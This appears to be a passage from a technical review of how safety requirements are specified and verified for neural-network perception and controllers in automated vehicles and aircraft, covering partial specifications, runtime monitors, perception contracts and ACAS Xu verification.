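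The limits don't carry over to other images. For frost, the correctness limit is 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on CIFAR-10, and Hu and colleagues state that each combination of task, image source and transformation needs its own human data. They suggest that a developer could reuse limits for road scenes from the same area, filmed with similar cameras. As evidence, they drew two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and obtained curves statistically indistinguishable from the full one. This test is weak because the full set contains both subsets. Limits for large objects may also be wrong for small ones. Blur that barely affects recognition of a car filling the picture could make a pedestrian 80 metres away unrecognisable, even though Δ for the whole image might be similar.

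Human performance can't supply a limit for some transformations. VIF works for changes such as noise, blur and colour, but not for a change of viewpoint, and nobody has a formula for changing a pedestrian's clothes. For lidar and radar, there is no everyday human ability to measure.

The requirements also don't apply where people fail. In fog too thick for anyone to recognise a car, they allow the network to give any answer, even though the vehicle may still be moving. A railway that wants a camera to spot obstacles a kilometre ahead may need more than human sight. Hu and colleagues chose a 200-millisecond look to make the comparison with a network fair, but a driver can watch a doubtful shape for several seconds, so the limits probably understate what an attentive driver can see.

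Matching human sight also does not establish how many accidents will follow. Suppose that the network in Pai's braking aid detected No Entry signs in 70% of images, with or without frost. It would meet the correctness requirement for frost, but under Pai's rule of six detections in 12 images, it would still fail to confirm about 3.9% of signs, even if its errors were independent. That is more than 190 times the tolerated rate. Hu and colleagues present their requirements as covering one aspect of correctness and hope to use them as evidence within a safety case. The approach is useful for that purpose because it gives a developer a reason for choosing a particular amount of frost, but the developer still needs another basis for setting the required recall.

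### The careful and competent driver

Regulators use human performance as a benchmark for the whole vehicle. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, in force since January 2021, holds the system responsible for collisions that a skilled and attentive driver could have prevented. Nobody can test a real driver in every scenario, so assessments use a simulated driver to determine which collisions were preventable. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes two models for this purpose, one based on reaction time and the other on fuzzy logic, which grades a situation by degrees of danger.

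The choice of driver model affects which collisions count as preventable. At 20 m/s, a driver who brakes at 7 m/s² stops within 44 metres if the reaction takes 0.75 seconds and within 59 metres if it takes 1.5 seconds. If an obstacle appears 50 metres ahead, only the driver who reacts faster can avoid it, so using a less skilled model driver excuses more collisions by the automated car. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the result also depends on how engineers describe a scenario in numbers, and that the size of this effect varies with the driver model and the pass criteria.

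The benchmark now applies well beyond lane keeping. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must support their claims with a safety case. The January draft required vehicles to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", and UN News (2026) describes the adopted standard in similar terms. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) object that simulated tests concentrate on avoiding collisions, which is only part of driving carefully, and outline broader criteria.

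Comparing the whole vehicle with a human driver avoids some of the difficulties of using human sight as the benchmark. It makes no difference whether the car detects a pedestrian by camera or radar, and a car that slows down in fog can match a careful driver even if its network detects pedestrians no better than a person does. Regulators can also add a limit on accidents. The 2023 survey notes that EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets its validation target as an accident rate per hour. But a developer who knows how well the vehicle must drive still has to work out what recall the pedestrian network needs.

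## What can be required when experts know only fragments?

Experts who cannot define a pedestrian can still state facts about pedestrians, such as that they don't float above the road, move ten metres between two video frames or stand three metres tall. A detector whose output contradicts one of these facts has made a mistake, even though the facts are not enough to recognise a pedestrian in an image. Salay and Czarnecki call a set of such statements a partial specification, and would require developers of learned components to write the strongest one they can.

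### Narrowing the output without fixing it

They treat the network as a function *F* and write a specification as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the input and output together:

for every input *I*: if pre(*I*) holds, then post(*I*, *F*(*I*)) holds

A partial specification, unlike a complete one, may permit many outputs for the same input. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an object is a pedestrian, the postcondition can be a necessary or a sufficient condition. A necessary condition is true of every pedestrian, so a detection that fails it is a false alarm. A sufficient condition is true only of pedestrians, so if an object meets it and the network reports nothing, the network has missed a pedestrian.

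Their necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. The earlier nine-foot limit from Salay and colleagues is safer, because the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8 feet 11 inches. Their sufficient condition is a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected. Many wheelchair users don't meet it, but a sufficient condition doesn't have to cover everyone. Both conditions hold only with high probability, because a shop mannequin meets the sufficient condition without being a pedestrian, and a performer on stilts can exceed even nine feet.

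The table applies the idea to a pedestrian detector. The height and body-part rules follow Salay and Czarnecki, and the others are illustrations. *D*ₜ is the set of pedestrians detected in frame *t*.

| Rule | Formal statement | KPI: share of frames in which | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | every *d* in *D*ₜ has height(*d*) < 2.74 m | a detected pedestrian is taller | False alarm |
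| Contact with the ground | every *d* in *D*ₜ has \|feet(*d*) − ground\| < 0.3 m | a pedestrian floats or sinks | False alarm, wrong position |
| Speed | distance moved since the last frame ≤ 12.5 m/s × Δ*t* | a pedestrian outruns any sprinter | Wrong position |
| Persistence | *d* in *D*ₜ₋₁ and in *D*ₜ₊₁, and not hidden at *t* ⇒ *d* in *D*ₜ | a pedestrian vanishes for one frame | Brief miss |
| Body parts | connected head, torso, arms and legs, upright ⇒ some *d* in *D*ₜ covers them | a whole body has no box | Miss |
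| Mirror image | *F*(mirrored *I*) = mirrored *F*(*I*) | mirroring changes the detections | Either |

Some of these rules need only geometry. For a level camera on a flat road, similar triangles give a person's height as

height = camera height × (height of the box in pixels) / (pixels from the horizon down to the feet)

With the camera 1.5 metres up, a box 120 pixels tall whose lower edge is 100 pixels below the horizon belongs to someone 1.8 metres tall. If a parked car hides the lower two-thirds of this person, the visible part is 40 pixels tall and ends 20 pixels below the horizon, so the formula gives 3 metres, which exceeds the height limit. Salay and colleagues suggest using this limit to filter out false positives, but here the filter would delete a real pedestrian who is about to step out from behind a car. It would be safer to keep the box and mark it as an unidentified obstacle.

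A rule also has to describe what people do, not what they should do. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, wrote 243 rules for 22 driving videos in which each bounding box carries some of 41 labels for road users, their actions and their locations. One rule is that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. The researchers left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people also cross elsewhere, and a network that had to obey this rule could never report them correctly. They also dropped every rule that the human labels contradicted, including the true rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, which conflicted with labelling errors. The remaining rules exclude almost all of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations but still leave the network about five million to choose from.

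### Rules in training

A developer can add a penalty for broken rules to the quantity that training minimises. Giunchiglia and colleagues used

penalty = α · Σ (1 − *t*(*r*ᵢ))

where *t*(*r*ᵢ) measures from 0 to 1 how far a prediction satisfies rule *i*, and α sets the weight of the rules against the labels. If the network scores a light 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green, one version of *t* gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52 for the rule against having both, so the penalty is 0.48α.

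They tried three versions of *t* on six video networks. For the most accurate network, the best version raised mean average precision from 30.78 to 31.78 out of 100. But none of the penalties significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule.

Correcting the output afterwards does guarantee compliance. Giunchiglia and colleagues gave each prediction to a solver, which found a permitted combination of labels within about a millisecond. When the solver changed as few labels as possible, all six networks became slightly less accurate. When it preferred to change the kinds of label that the network usually got wrong, the most accurate network stayed at 30.78, or reached 31.81 with the penalty as well. Full compliance with 243 rules raised this network's accuracy by at most 0.03 points, which suggests that compliance is not good evidence of correctness.

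Newer methods build the correction into the network. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes a final layer that adjusts the network's probabilities slightly so that the most probable answer is a permitted one. In its example, the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2, but a rule requires yellow. The layer raises yellow to 0.405 and lowers the leading colour from 0.5 to 0.395. When several outputs are linked, the layer settles them one at a time, and each decision restricts the next.

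On game maps of 30 by 30 squares, the layer always produced a valid path. Approximate methods did so less than 7% of the time, and earlier exact methods ran out of time. The layer got 66% of Sudoku boards entirely right, compared with 25% for the best competing method that could handle the task. If the guarantee held for every board, about a third of its boards followed all the rules of Sudoku but were still wrong. The layer always outputs the permitted answer to which the network gave the highest probability, and that answer may be wrong.

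Konathala and colleagues' layer handles choices among categories, and they did not test it on road scenes. For distances and positions, *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) presents a layer whose outputs are guaranteed to satisfy rules made of linear inequalities. Such rules can describe the edges of a road or the outline of an obstacle, and the paper demonstrates the layer on recorded trajectories.

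When a hard constraint in the final layer enforces a rule, no frame can break the rule in the final output, however poor the network is, so a lack of violations there isn't evidence of safety. For example, a layer that enforced the height limit could shrink a three-metre phantom to 2.7 metres and leave it in the road. A developer who wants the rule to reveal errors has to count violations before the layer corrects the output.

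Somebody also has to translate each rule into logic correctly. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, used language models for this and found that the models' formulas often resembled those of human experts, though the quality depended on how detailed the description was. In a hard constraint, a formula that is too strict is worse than one that is too permissive and allows wrong answers, because the network can never give some of the right answers.

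The paper's introductory example has a problem of this kind. It formalizes the rule that a car can move forward when the light is green and the road is clear as (green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward. This formula forbids only waiting at a green light when the road is clear, so it permits driving through a red light. The safety rule is the converse, forward ⇒ (green ∧ clear).

### Testing without labels

If a rule is true of every correct output, any violation is an error, and a program can find it without knowing the right answer. A developer can therefore test the network on every frame a fleet records instead of the small share that people have labelled. The share of frames that break a rule is a lower limit on the share with errors, so a high value is enough to reject a network, but a developer needs other evidence to accept one when the value is low.

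Giunchiglia and colleagues ran this test on their six networks before adding any penalty or correction. More than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and all six networks sometimes predicted that a light was both red and green. Writing the rules took negligible effort compared with labelling the videos.

Many of the violations behind the 90% figure may come from boxes that a vehicle would ignore anyway. The share of rule-breaking predictions was lowest when a label needed a score of only 0.1 to count, and rose to 99% when it needed 0.9. Contradictions should become rarer as fewer labels count, so the rise must come from missing labels. A box with no labels breaks exactly two rules: every box must contain a road user or traffic light, and everything except a traffic light must have a location. The average prediction also broke about two rules. A safety engineer would therefore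 want a separate count for each rule.

Rules such as the one about mirror images need no knowledge of traffic. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (2025) rates a detector by how well its boxes agree across several altered copies of one image, using only the detector's outputs. The score agrees with conventional measures where labels exist, but like local robustness, it misses mistakes the detector repeats in every copy.

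### Checks during operation

The same rules can run in the vehicle. Salay and Czarnecki describe a monitor, developed to a high safety level, that switches the function off and brings the vehicle to a safe state when an output breaks the partial specification. In a milder version, the software falls back on a cruder rule when the network's confidence is low. For example, it still treats an object detected as a pedestrian as one if the object is under eight feet tall. The planner then allows for unpredictable movement, but the vehicle will be too careful around some bins and signposts.

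In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor based on concepts such as wheels, ears and metal. For each image, the monitor records which of 18 concepts are stronger than which others inside an image classifier, then checks whether the pattern looks more like those from correctly classified images or those from mistakes. It was right about 80% of the time, both for ordinary misclassifications and for images altered to fool the network.

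An accuracy of 80% is too low for a monitor that triggers a fallback such as stopping a car. Suppose the classifier is right on 97% of images and the monitor is 80% accurate on both right and wrong answers. In 10,000 images, the monitor would catch 240 of the 300 mistakes but also raise an alarm on 1,940 correct answers, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that checks built on domain knowledge seem to raise more false alarms than other kinds, and that they have to be designed separately for each task. Simple physical rules may raise fewer false alarms, since correct detections rarely break them, but they also catch fewer mistakes.

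### Rules about concepts instead of pixels

An expert can readily say that trucks have wheels and no ears, but not what either looks like in pixels. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, let experts write rules in these terms, for example

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

which requires that whenever the network answers "truck", the image contains stronger signs of wheels than of ears. The rule concerns the network's reasons as well as its answer, so it can expose shortcuts that don't lower accuracy.

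They measure the strength of a concept with CLIP, a vision-language model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a caption that match get similar embeddings. The network under test has its own embeddings, so the researchers fit a linear map from these to CLIP's. The strength of "wheels" in an image is then the similarity between the image's mapped embedding and CLIP's embedding of phrases about wheels. They obtained 522 rules for ten kinds of object and 18 concepts. A solver can check each rule over a whole region of embeddings within seconds, because it has to analyse only the network's last layer.

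Spatial rules suit scene graphs, which list the objects in a scene and the relations between them, such as "pedestrian, in front of, car". *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) proposes writing a required or forbidden arrangement as a graph with some details left open, then checking whether the graph of the current scene fits it. The comparison method isn't yet suitable for use in a moving vehicle. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) adds rules about time, such as "the robot must not drop an object before reaching the deposit box". Its basic statements, such as "the gripper is holding an object", are conditions on embeddings.

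Concept rules can also carry an expert's oversights into the specification. For example, a correct detection of a wheelchair user may break a rule that pedestrians show stronger signs of legs than of wheels.

### The concept detector has no specification either

All these methods need a component that recognises wheels, legs or a held object, and that component is usually another neural network. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Their sufficient condition defines a pedestrian by legs, arms, a torso and a head, but nobody can fully specify those parts either.

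Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to the concept map. They validate the map statistically, by checking how often test images of trucks satisfy the truck rules. The rates were consistently high except for rules about text on the truck. But the linear map explains only about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. In one example, CLIP correctly classified a picture of a plane, but the network under test classified it as a ship. When CLIP was given the network's mapped embedding, it also classified the picture as a ship. The mapped concepts reflect how the network represents the image, including its errors. This helps explain why a network fails, but checking whether the network is right requires a source of concepts that doesn't depend on it.

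An independent model can be a poor judge as well. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used two vision-language models, Qwen and Cosmos, to flag unsafe driving in simulated scenarios they had not seen before. On their own, Qwen flagged 4.6% of the unsafe cases and Cosmos flagged 39.1%. After the researchers trained a scoring step on the models' embeddings and calibrated it with labelled examples, the figures rose to 89.6% and 88.4%. However, neighbouring video frames are too alike for the calibration's statistical guarantee to hold. The improvement also depended on labels, which the researchers say are hard to obtain for violations such as failing to yield.

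One response is to choose concepts that people can inspect. Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing a body as a wire frame of connected parts. Software can fit the frame to an image and a reviewer can check it by eye, although the fitting still relies partly on training examples. Another response is to base rules on measurements. Speed and contact with the ground depend on distances and times, which a lidar and a clock can measure without recognising anything. Using measurements stops the regress, but only for rules that experts can state in physical terms.

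### Does this requirement need a network at all?

Before any of this, Salay and Czarnecki would require the developer to assess whether conventional code could acceptably meet each safety requirement. If it could, the developer must use conventional code. They argue that conventional code could meet the requirement "Detect all obstacles within 10 metres", because ordinary signal processing of lidar and radar can find obstacles. It could not meet "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", because nobody can specify a pedestrian. The obstacle requirement is also stronger, since every pedestrian is an obstacle.

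A developer can therefore strengthen a requirement until code can meet it, or split a component so that code handles the obstacles and a network handles only what depends on knowing what kind of obstacles they are. In an arrangement called a safety envelope, the code and the network run side by side, but the vehicle relies on the code alone for safety. The network may make the ride smoother within the limits the code sets.

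Ferreira and colleagues object that stopping for every sensed object is too conservative. An emergency brake should stop the car for a pedestrian but slow it only slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal is not enough to distinguish the two. Salay and Czarnecki concede a rarer case, in which a car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which is a person.

The gate works best at low speed. A car travelling at 30 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops within about 9 metres, so detecting obstacles within 10 metres is enough. At 50 km/h it needs about 21 metres, and at motorway speeds far more. Few laser points reach a person at those longer distances, and a car that braked for every drifting plastic bag at motorway speed would endanger the traffic behind it. The term "obstacle" also isn't fully specified until someone decides which objects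 are small or soft enough to drive over. Conventional code can also be fragile, as road tests of Lambertenghi and colleagues' rule-based lidar system showed.

### A detector that reports nothing

A network can satisfy nearly every rule in this section while missing every pedestrian. The ROAD-R rules apply only to the boxes a network draws, so a network that draws no boxes can't violate them. An empty output also satisfies the pedestrian table's rules on height, ground contact, speed, persistence and mirror images. A developer who judged a network by the height, ground contact and speed rules would have a reason to raise its confidence threshold. The network would then produce fewer detections and so fewer violations, but it would also miss more people.

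The persistence rule catches a detector that loses someone for a moment, but not one that never saw them. Only the body-part rule demands a detection where there was none, and it depends on another network to find the parts. A second sensor offers a better-grounded rule of the same kind:

the lidar measures an object of roughly human size in the car's path ⇒ the camera network reports something there

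The KPI is the share of frames with such an object in which the network reports nothing, so a network that never reports anything would score 100%. The network may answer "post" or "bin", so the rule doesn't force it to call everything a pedestrian. But the rule can't be used to detect cases where both the network and the lidar miss a person, or where the network mistakes a person for a bin.

Salay and Czarnecki's adapted requirement combines the strongest available partial specification with requirements on the training and testing data, and the two together have to cover the hazard. Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider partial specification viable but find it hard to define how much is sufficient, and look to runtime monitoring to fill the gaps. For the pedestrian network, the rules can expose errors on millions of unlabelled frames, but the developer still has to measure recall on labelled images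 to find out how many people the network misses.

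## How much error can the control loop tolerate, and what can be required of a learned controller?

Experts usually know much more about how a car steers or an aircraft descends than about which pixels show a pedestrian or a runway. They can use their knowledge of the vehicle's motion to calculate how large an error in a network's output the vehicle can tolerate before it becomes unsafe. They can then set that limit as a requirement on perception without having to describe the images.

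### An error limit from the physics

Suppose a camera network measures how far a car is from the centre of its lane, and the controller corrects half the measured offset at each step. Wind and bumps then push the car up to 0.1 metres to either side. If *x* is the true offset, *e* the measurement error and *d* the disturbance, the next offset is

*x*′ = *x* − ½(*x* + *e*) + *d* = ½*x* − ½*e* + *d*

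The car has to stay within 0.5 metres of the centre. In the worst case, it is already 0.5 metres off centre, and the error and the disturbance both push it outwards. Then 0.25 + ½|*e*| + 0.1 must not exceed 0.5, so the error can be at most 0.3 metres.

This limit is a simple perception contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract as a set of permitted outputs for every true state that meets two conditions, conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the network's output always lies in the set, in all the environmental conditions covered. Correctness means that every output in the set keeps the controlled system safe. In the example, the set runs from *x* − 0.3 to *x* + 0.3. The inequality proves correctness, but a developer can only test conformance. Widening the set makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder.

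An error limit of 0.3 metres is stricter than necessary for most positions. A car in the centre of the lane can tolerate an error of 0.8 metres. When the car is 0.5 metres to the right of centre, the network may underestimate the offset by only 0.3 metres but may overestimate it by 1.3 metres, because an overestimate makes the car steer back more strongly. An average such as the mean squared error in the York lane-keeping study does not account for the car's position or the direction of the error.

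The limit also depends on the controller. If it corrects a fraction *k* of the measured offset, the error may be at most 0.5 − 0.1/*k* metres. A controller that corrects a quarter of the offset tolerates an error of 0.1 metres, and one that corrects a fifth tolerates none. A developer whose network can't meet the limit may be able to change the controller instead.

Rueß and Burton give the general rule, where *S* is the set of safe states:

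for every *x* in *S*: perception(*x*) ∈ wp(controller)(*S*)

Here wp stands for "weakest precondition", the set of all outputs after which the controller keeps the system in *S*. They add that the requirement still holds if the controller changes, provided the new precondition lies within the old one, but the old one should lie within the new. A network that meets an error limit of 0.3 metres is not good enough for a new controller that tolerates only 0.1 metres.

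### Contracts built from data

Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, built contracts for a simulated electric car whose network, LaneNet, finds lane markings. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into up to 160 cells. In each cell they compared at least 300 of the network's outputs with the true values and fitted a linear formula for its typical output. The typical output often differed from the true value because the network had a different bias in each cell. An optimiser then searched for the output closest to the typical one that would make the controller break the requirement, and the distance between the two set the size of the contract.

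More than 90% of test outputs fell within the contract in several of the smallest cells, but very few did in a band of cells that included the lane centre. This was because Hsieh and colleagues, to make the proof work, had required that a combined error in position and heading never grow from one step to the next. A perfectly centred car can meet that requirement only with a perfect measurement. In the worked example, too, a rule that the car must never move further from the centre allows no error at the centre, even without wind, whereas the actual safety limit allows 0.8 metres there.

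Hsieh and colleagues consider the failures near the centre unimportant because the car is safest there. They also warn against treating the share of conforming outputs as a probability of safety, since they sampled positions and lighting evenly rather than in proportion to how often each occurs on the road.

Li and colleagues applied contracts to a simulated aircraft landing from 2.3 kilometres out. A network finds key points on the runway, other software calculates the aircraft's position from them, and the aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. Their method learns a contract from samples over a range of light levels and sun angles, then calculates everywhere the aircraft could go if the network produced any output the contract allows. If any of those positions fall outside the boxes, the method discards the lighting in which the network does worst, divides the starting positions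 into smaller groups and learns a new contract.

After 12 rounds, all the calculated positions lay inside the boxes, and 92.4% of the sampled outputs conformed. The method also produced part of an operating domain that nobody had specified. It excluded one region with almost normal daylight because a sun 14° to 23° from the runway direction caused glare that hid the key points. The network worked with the sun at the same angle when the surrounding light was much dimmer.

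The safety proof assumes that every output meets the contract, but about one in 13 sampled outputs did not. Li and colleagues therefore simulated 30 landings in the accepted lighting. About 410 of 30,000 outputs broke the contract, but the aircraft stayed in its boxes every time. In the excluded lighting, it left them in eight landings out of ten. The control loop evidently tolerates some violations, but with only 30 successful landings, the true failure rate could be almost 10% per landing, far above the 10⁻⁹ that Durand and colleagues allow for a catastrophic error.

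For a drone flying through gates, Li and colleagues aimed for only 70% conformance because the drone's perception was so sensitive. They also note that the guarantees make sense only if conditions in service follow the same distribution as the samples.

### Acting on the worst state that fits the output

In service, the software has access to the network's output but not the true state, so it can't check the contract directly. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) inverts the contract by using a second network to estimate the set of true states that could have produced the output. The controller then acts on the most dangerous state in that set. If the detector puts the car ahead at 30 metres and the set runs from 22 to 35 metres, the controller brakes as if the gap were 22 metres.

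They tested the method in 54 simulated scenarios that combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With LaneNet and a YOLO object detector, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and journeys took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) had used a similar idea to land a quadcopter safely where a controller without it failed.

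In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the estimated set did not always contain the true state. On test data that the second network had not seen, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. When the first network breaks its contract, safety therefore depends on a second network that has its own contract to meet and can also fail. Safety also varied with the controller. Of the three steering methods, all tested on the same tracks in the same weather, one accounted for nine of the 12 failures and another for none.

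The safety proof also assumes that any action that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This assumption suits braking better than steering. Braking as if the gap were 22 metres is normally safe when the gap is 35 metres. For lane keeping, however, Miao and colleagues illustrate risk by the distance from the lane centre. By that measure, a car at the left edge of the lane and one at the right edge are equally at risk, although they need to steer in opposite directions.

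### Finding the limits by simulation or search

*Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh, Hari and colleagues, 2021) proposes using simulation to find the tolerable error in complicated traffic, where it can't be derived from a single inequality. Engineers start with a scenario that the vehicle handles safely with perfect information. They add errors to the positions, speeds and other data that reach the planning software, and record whether the vehicle comes too close to anything. The boundary between harmless and harmful errors becomes the requirement. It might state the largest permitted error in the vehicle's own position, along and across the road, and how far ahead, behind and to the side perception must identify every object.

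The requirement can then vary by location. Singh and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA suggest that highway driving requires both high recall and high precision, while high recall alone might be enough in a pedestrian zone.

The search is very large. A ten-second scenario with ten steps a second and five objects, each described by four numbers, contains 2,000 values that could be wrong. Singh and colleagues would leave out impossible errors, such as a car in the sky, and objects that could not collide with the vehicle. They would also use a simulator that calculates movement without drawing realistic images. To limit the search, they suggest first finding the largest harmless error in each value with all the others correct.

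That can only be a starting point. In the worked example, a single error of 0.8 metres is harmless for a car that begins in the centre of the lane, but two in a row could leave it 0.75 metres off centre. Combinations of errors therefore have to be searched as well. Singh and colleagues describe the method but report no experiments.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to derive the requirement. Their example is TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from a taxiway's centreline and which way it is pointing. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35° from it. They modelled the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite set of states and allowed the network to output anything. The algorithm worked backwards from the unsafe states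 and removed the outputs that led there. The remaining outputs define the weakest assumption, which a network must satisfy for the modelled system to be safe.

In the coarsest version, position and heading each have three ranges, so the network has nine possible outputs. When the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 metres to one side and turned by 11.7° to 35°, three of the nine are acceptable. The network may output the correct position and heading, the correct heading with a position near the centreline, or the correct position with a nearly straight heading. All three make the controller give the same turn command. An industrial partner was using such statements to help write requirements for the network. With 101 position ranges instead of three, the algorithm took 82 seconds.

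Păsăreanu and colleagues also derived a runtime monitor that needs only the network's outputs. It is so strict that the probability of a violation approached 1 the longer the aircraft taxied, even for the more accurate of two networks. They calculated this probability from how often the network confused one state with another on 11,108 images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) takes the same approach. Both calculations assume that the chance of an error depends on the aircraft's state but not on the previous error. Like Pai's binomial formula, they can therefore underestimate failures when a shadow causes errors in consecutive images.

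### A controller with a complete answer table

When a network chooses the vehicle's action from a few meaningful numbers instead of an image, experts can write requirements for the network directly, as Cheng and colleagues did for their motorway networks. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It uses the distance, direction, heading and speed of an intruding aircraft to advise a weak or strong turn to either side or to report "clear of conflict".

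The developers of ACAS Xu calculated the best advice for a fine grid of situations and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. Because the table could be too large for certified aircraft computers, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. A tester can compare the networks with the table at any grid point, whereas a pedestrian detector has no such reference. The networks might still give bad advice between grid points.

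*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used a verifier to look for such errors. Each of a network's 300 internal units outputs the larger of zero and its input. Fixing which units output zero would reduce the network to linear equations, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex temporarily lets some units break the output rule, repairs them, and tries a unit's two cases separately only when repair keeps failing. It either finds an input that violates a property or proves that none exists.

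The researchers checked ten properties. The last column below gives the share of one network's input space that each property covers, calculated from the researchers' published input limits and assuming all values are equally likely.

| Property | Networks | Result | Input space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays within a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 0.02% |
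| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 0.02% |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | Proved | under 0.00001% |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: not "clear" | 42 | Proved | One exact heading |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | under 0.00001% |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 0.05% |
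| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | 100% |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 0.1% |
| 9. Intruder near after weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | under 0.00001% |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 0.003% |

No proved property covers more than about 0.05% of a network's input space, and the attempt to prove the only property that covers all of it timed out. A small region can still be important, since an intruder directly ahead matters more than most other situations. But a reviewer who read only the properties' short English descriptions would greatly overestimate what had been proved. The description of Property 6 seems to cover every distant intruder, while the formal version covers only those whose heading is within about 0.3° of exactly opposite.

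For property 8, the verifier found a violation on an input where the network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They accepted the violation of property 2 because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and concluded that the expert requirement was wrong. Without the reference table, it would be harder to tell whether the network or the requirement was wrong.

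*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, which are often used on images, and still cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign of the technique's potential. Such tools may let developers prove more, but someone still has to specify the property to be proved.

### Correct advice at each step and a collision at the end

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, but a collision results from several pieces in sequence. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the aircraft's movement. They made the task easy by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight. They also rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which left a finite number of cases. They then worked backwards from every possible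 collision.

Within a minute they found collisions, which also occurred when they replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Random testing could easily miss such cases. For encounters in which the aircraft's vertical separation was changing, 1.5 million random simulations produced an average of 0.07 collisions, or about one per 21 million simulations.

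A check of 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes, proved the rounded system safe for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof doesn't cover the original networks, but a manufacturer could install the rounding step as part of the product. This method works because the networks have only five inputs. It wouldn't work for a network that takes camera images, which have far too many possible values.

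The reference table did not prevent these collisions. It specifies what to advise in each situation, but that doesn't guarantee that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, not the table, so we can't tell from the collisions whether the table or its compression was at fault.

### Rules about time, limits on actions and rewards

Temporal logic lets engineers state requirements on sequences. Its basic operators mean "always" and "eventually", often with a time limit, as in

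always (obstacle in the braking zone ⇒ braking begins within 0.5 seconds)

A formula can also provide a KPI. If a vehicle must always stay at least 2 metres from other objects and its closest approach was 3.1 metres, it met the requirement with a margin of 1.1 metres. A negative margin would measure how badly it failed.

In another of Bak and Tran's collisions, the advice changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact. The intruder had just passed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle that describes its direction jumps from −180° to 180°. This change in advice would have violated a rule against reversing a turn within five seconds. But property 9 requires such a reversal, from weak right to strong left, when an intruder is near. An expert would have to say when a reversal is justified, which is harder than writing either rule alone.

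The safety envelope that Salay and Czarnecki propose for perception can also limit what a learned controller does. Rueß and Burton define the envelope as a set of states known to be safe, such as those that keep the RSS following distance, and require every action that starts in the set to end in it.

The envelope still depends on perception. In the lane example, suppose a learned controller chooses the correction freely. If the measurement is perfect, the envelope can allow any correction that brings the car within 0.4 metres of the centre, leaving 0.1 metres for the wind. If the measurement may be wrong by 0.3 metres, the correction has to bring the *measured* offset within 0.1 metres. A larger measurement error leaves the controller less freedom, and an error of 0.4 metres leaves it none. Rueß and Burton add that engineers still know very little about constructing envelopes systematically.

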